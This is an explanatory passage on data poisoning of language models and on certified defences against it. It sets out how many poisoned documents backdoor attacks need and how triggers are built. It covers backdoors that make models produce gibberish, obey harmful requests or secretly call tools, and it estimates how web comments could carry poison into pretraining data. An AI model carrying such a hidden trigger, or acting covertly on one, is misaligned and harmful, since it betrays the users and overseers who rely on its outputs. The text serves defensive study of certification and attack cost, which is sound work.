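As stated, the conjecture seems wrong for very noisy labels. If 51% of the training examples for an input have the correct label, a learner needs about 4,100 examples for the majority label to be correct 90% of the time. With a million examples, N/n is about 244, but the correct label leads by about 20,000, so an attacker would have to flip around 10,000 labels to overturn a simple majority. The discrepancy grows without limit as the labels get noisier, so no constant factor can account for it. The first two proofs assume labels without noise, and the third proves only a minimum for the number of clean examples needed. This exception doesn't count against DPA, because DPA with one example in each part is the same simple majority vote.

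The conjecture also concerns an attack on one chosen input. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that the conjecture may overestimate an attacker who wants to cause errors across the whole test set, because the same poisoned examples may not work against every input.

### How many poisoned examples an attack needs

For large language models, the number of poisoned examples seems to matter more than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Larger models got proportionally more data, at about 20 tokens per parameter.

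Each poisoned document consisted of the start of an ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, it worked on every size of model, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. It didn't work with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

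Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

The study didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment with a trigger that switches the model's language from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) measures how well the attack survives each of several stages of later training, in models of up to 4 billion parameters.

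Other behaviours may need more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B that tested a backdoor that makes the model secretly call a software tool. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples acquired the backdoor, and success became common from about 1,000. Here too, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. 750 examples were near the threshold even when they made up 49% of the data.

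An attacker also has to get the poison into the training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment posted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of ending up in the final training data. At that rate, an attacker would have to comment on about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the data, which the paper describes as feasible with automated commenting.

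These numbers may not be minimums, because a better attack might succeed with fewer than 250 documents. A better attack might also lower a defence's measured accuracy.

### Comparing a certificate with an attack

Papers often state certificates as a fraction of the training set, which can make them look stronger or weaker than they are. When PECAN splits the CIFAR-10 training set into 50 parts, it can certify against changes to at most 0.025% of the set. That is over 150 times the 0.00016% that was enough to poison the largest language model tested. But the certificate covers only 12 replaced images, while the attack used 250 documents.

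To compare a certificate with an attack properly, the defender has to multiply the certified fraction by the number of training examples and check that both are measured in the same units. Souly and colleagues' percentages are shares of tokens, while certificates are usually stated in whole examples. Their attacker also adds documents, which a certificate limited to replacements doesn't cover. PECAN's malware test is one of the few fair comparisons, because the certificate had to cover the 600 programs that the attack altered.

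Even when the units match, a radius certified for one task isn't valid for another. Bagging can certify up to 393 replaced images on MNIST, but that isn't evidence that it could protect a language model from 250 poisoned documents. The radius depends on how often the models agree and how little data each one needs. A model can learn to recognise digits fairly well from a hundred images, but it needs far more than a hundred documents to learn a language.

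For DPA to certify a prediction against 250 inserted documents, it would have to divide the training data into at least 500 parts, and the models trained on them would all have to agree. If the defender divided the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model into 500 parts, each would have 520 million tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, far smaller than the smallest one in the study. Training all 500 would take only about 1/500 of the computation that the single large model needs, but the defender would have to replace that model with a vote among very small ones.

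More data would help, because the attack needs about the same number of documents regardless of the size of the training set. With ten times as much text, each of the 500 models could train on ten times as much without changing the certificate. But Souly and colleagues note that a larger dataset also gives an attacker more places to insert documents.

Fine-tuning sets are much smaller, so the same approach fails sooner. The largest clean dataset in the *SilentCall* experiments had 3,181 examples. Certifying against 750 insertions would mean splitting the data into at least 1,500 parts, which leaves fewer than three examples for each model.

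A vote is also harder to define for generated text, because two language models can give equally good answers in different words. A defender could certify each next token separately, but the guarantee would cover a whole answer only if every token in it had a large enough certified radius.
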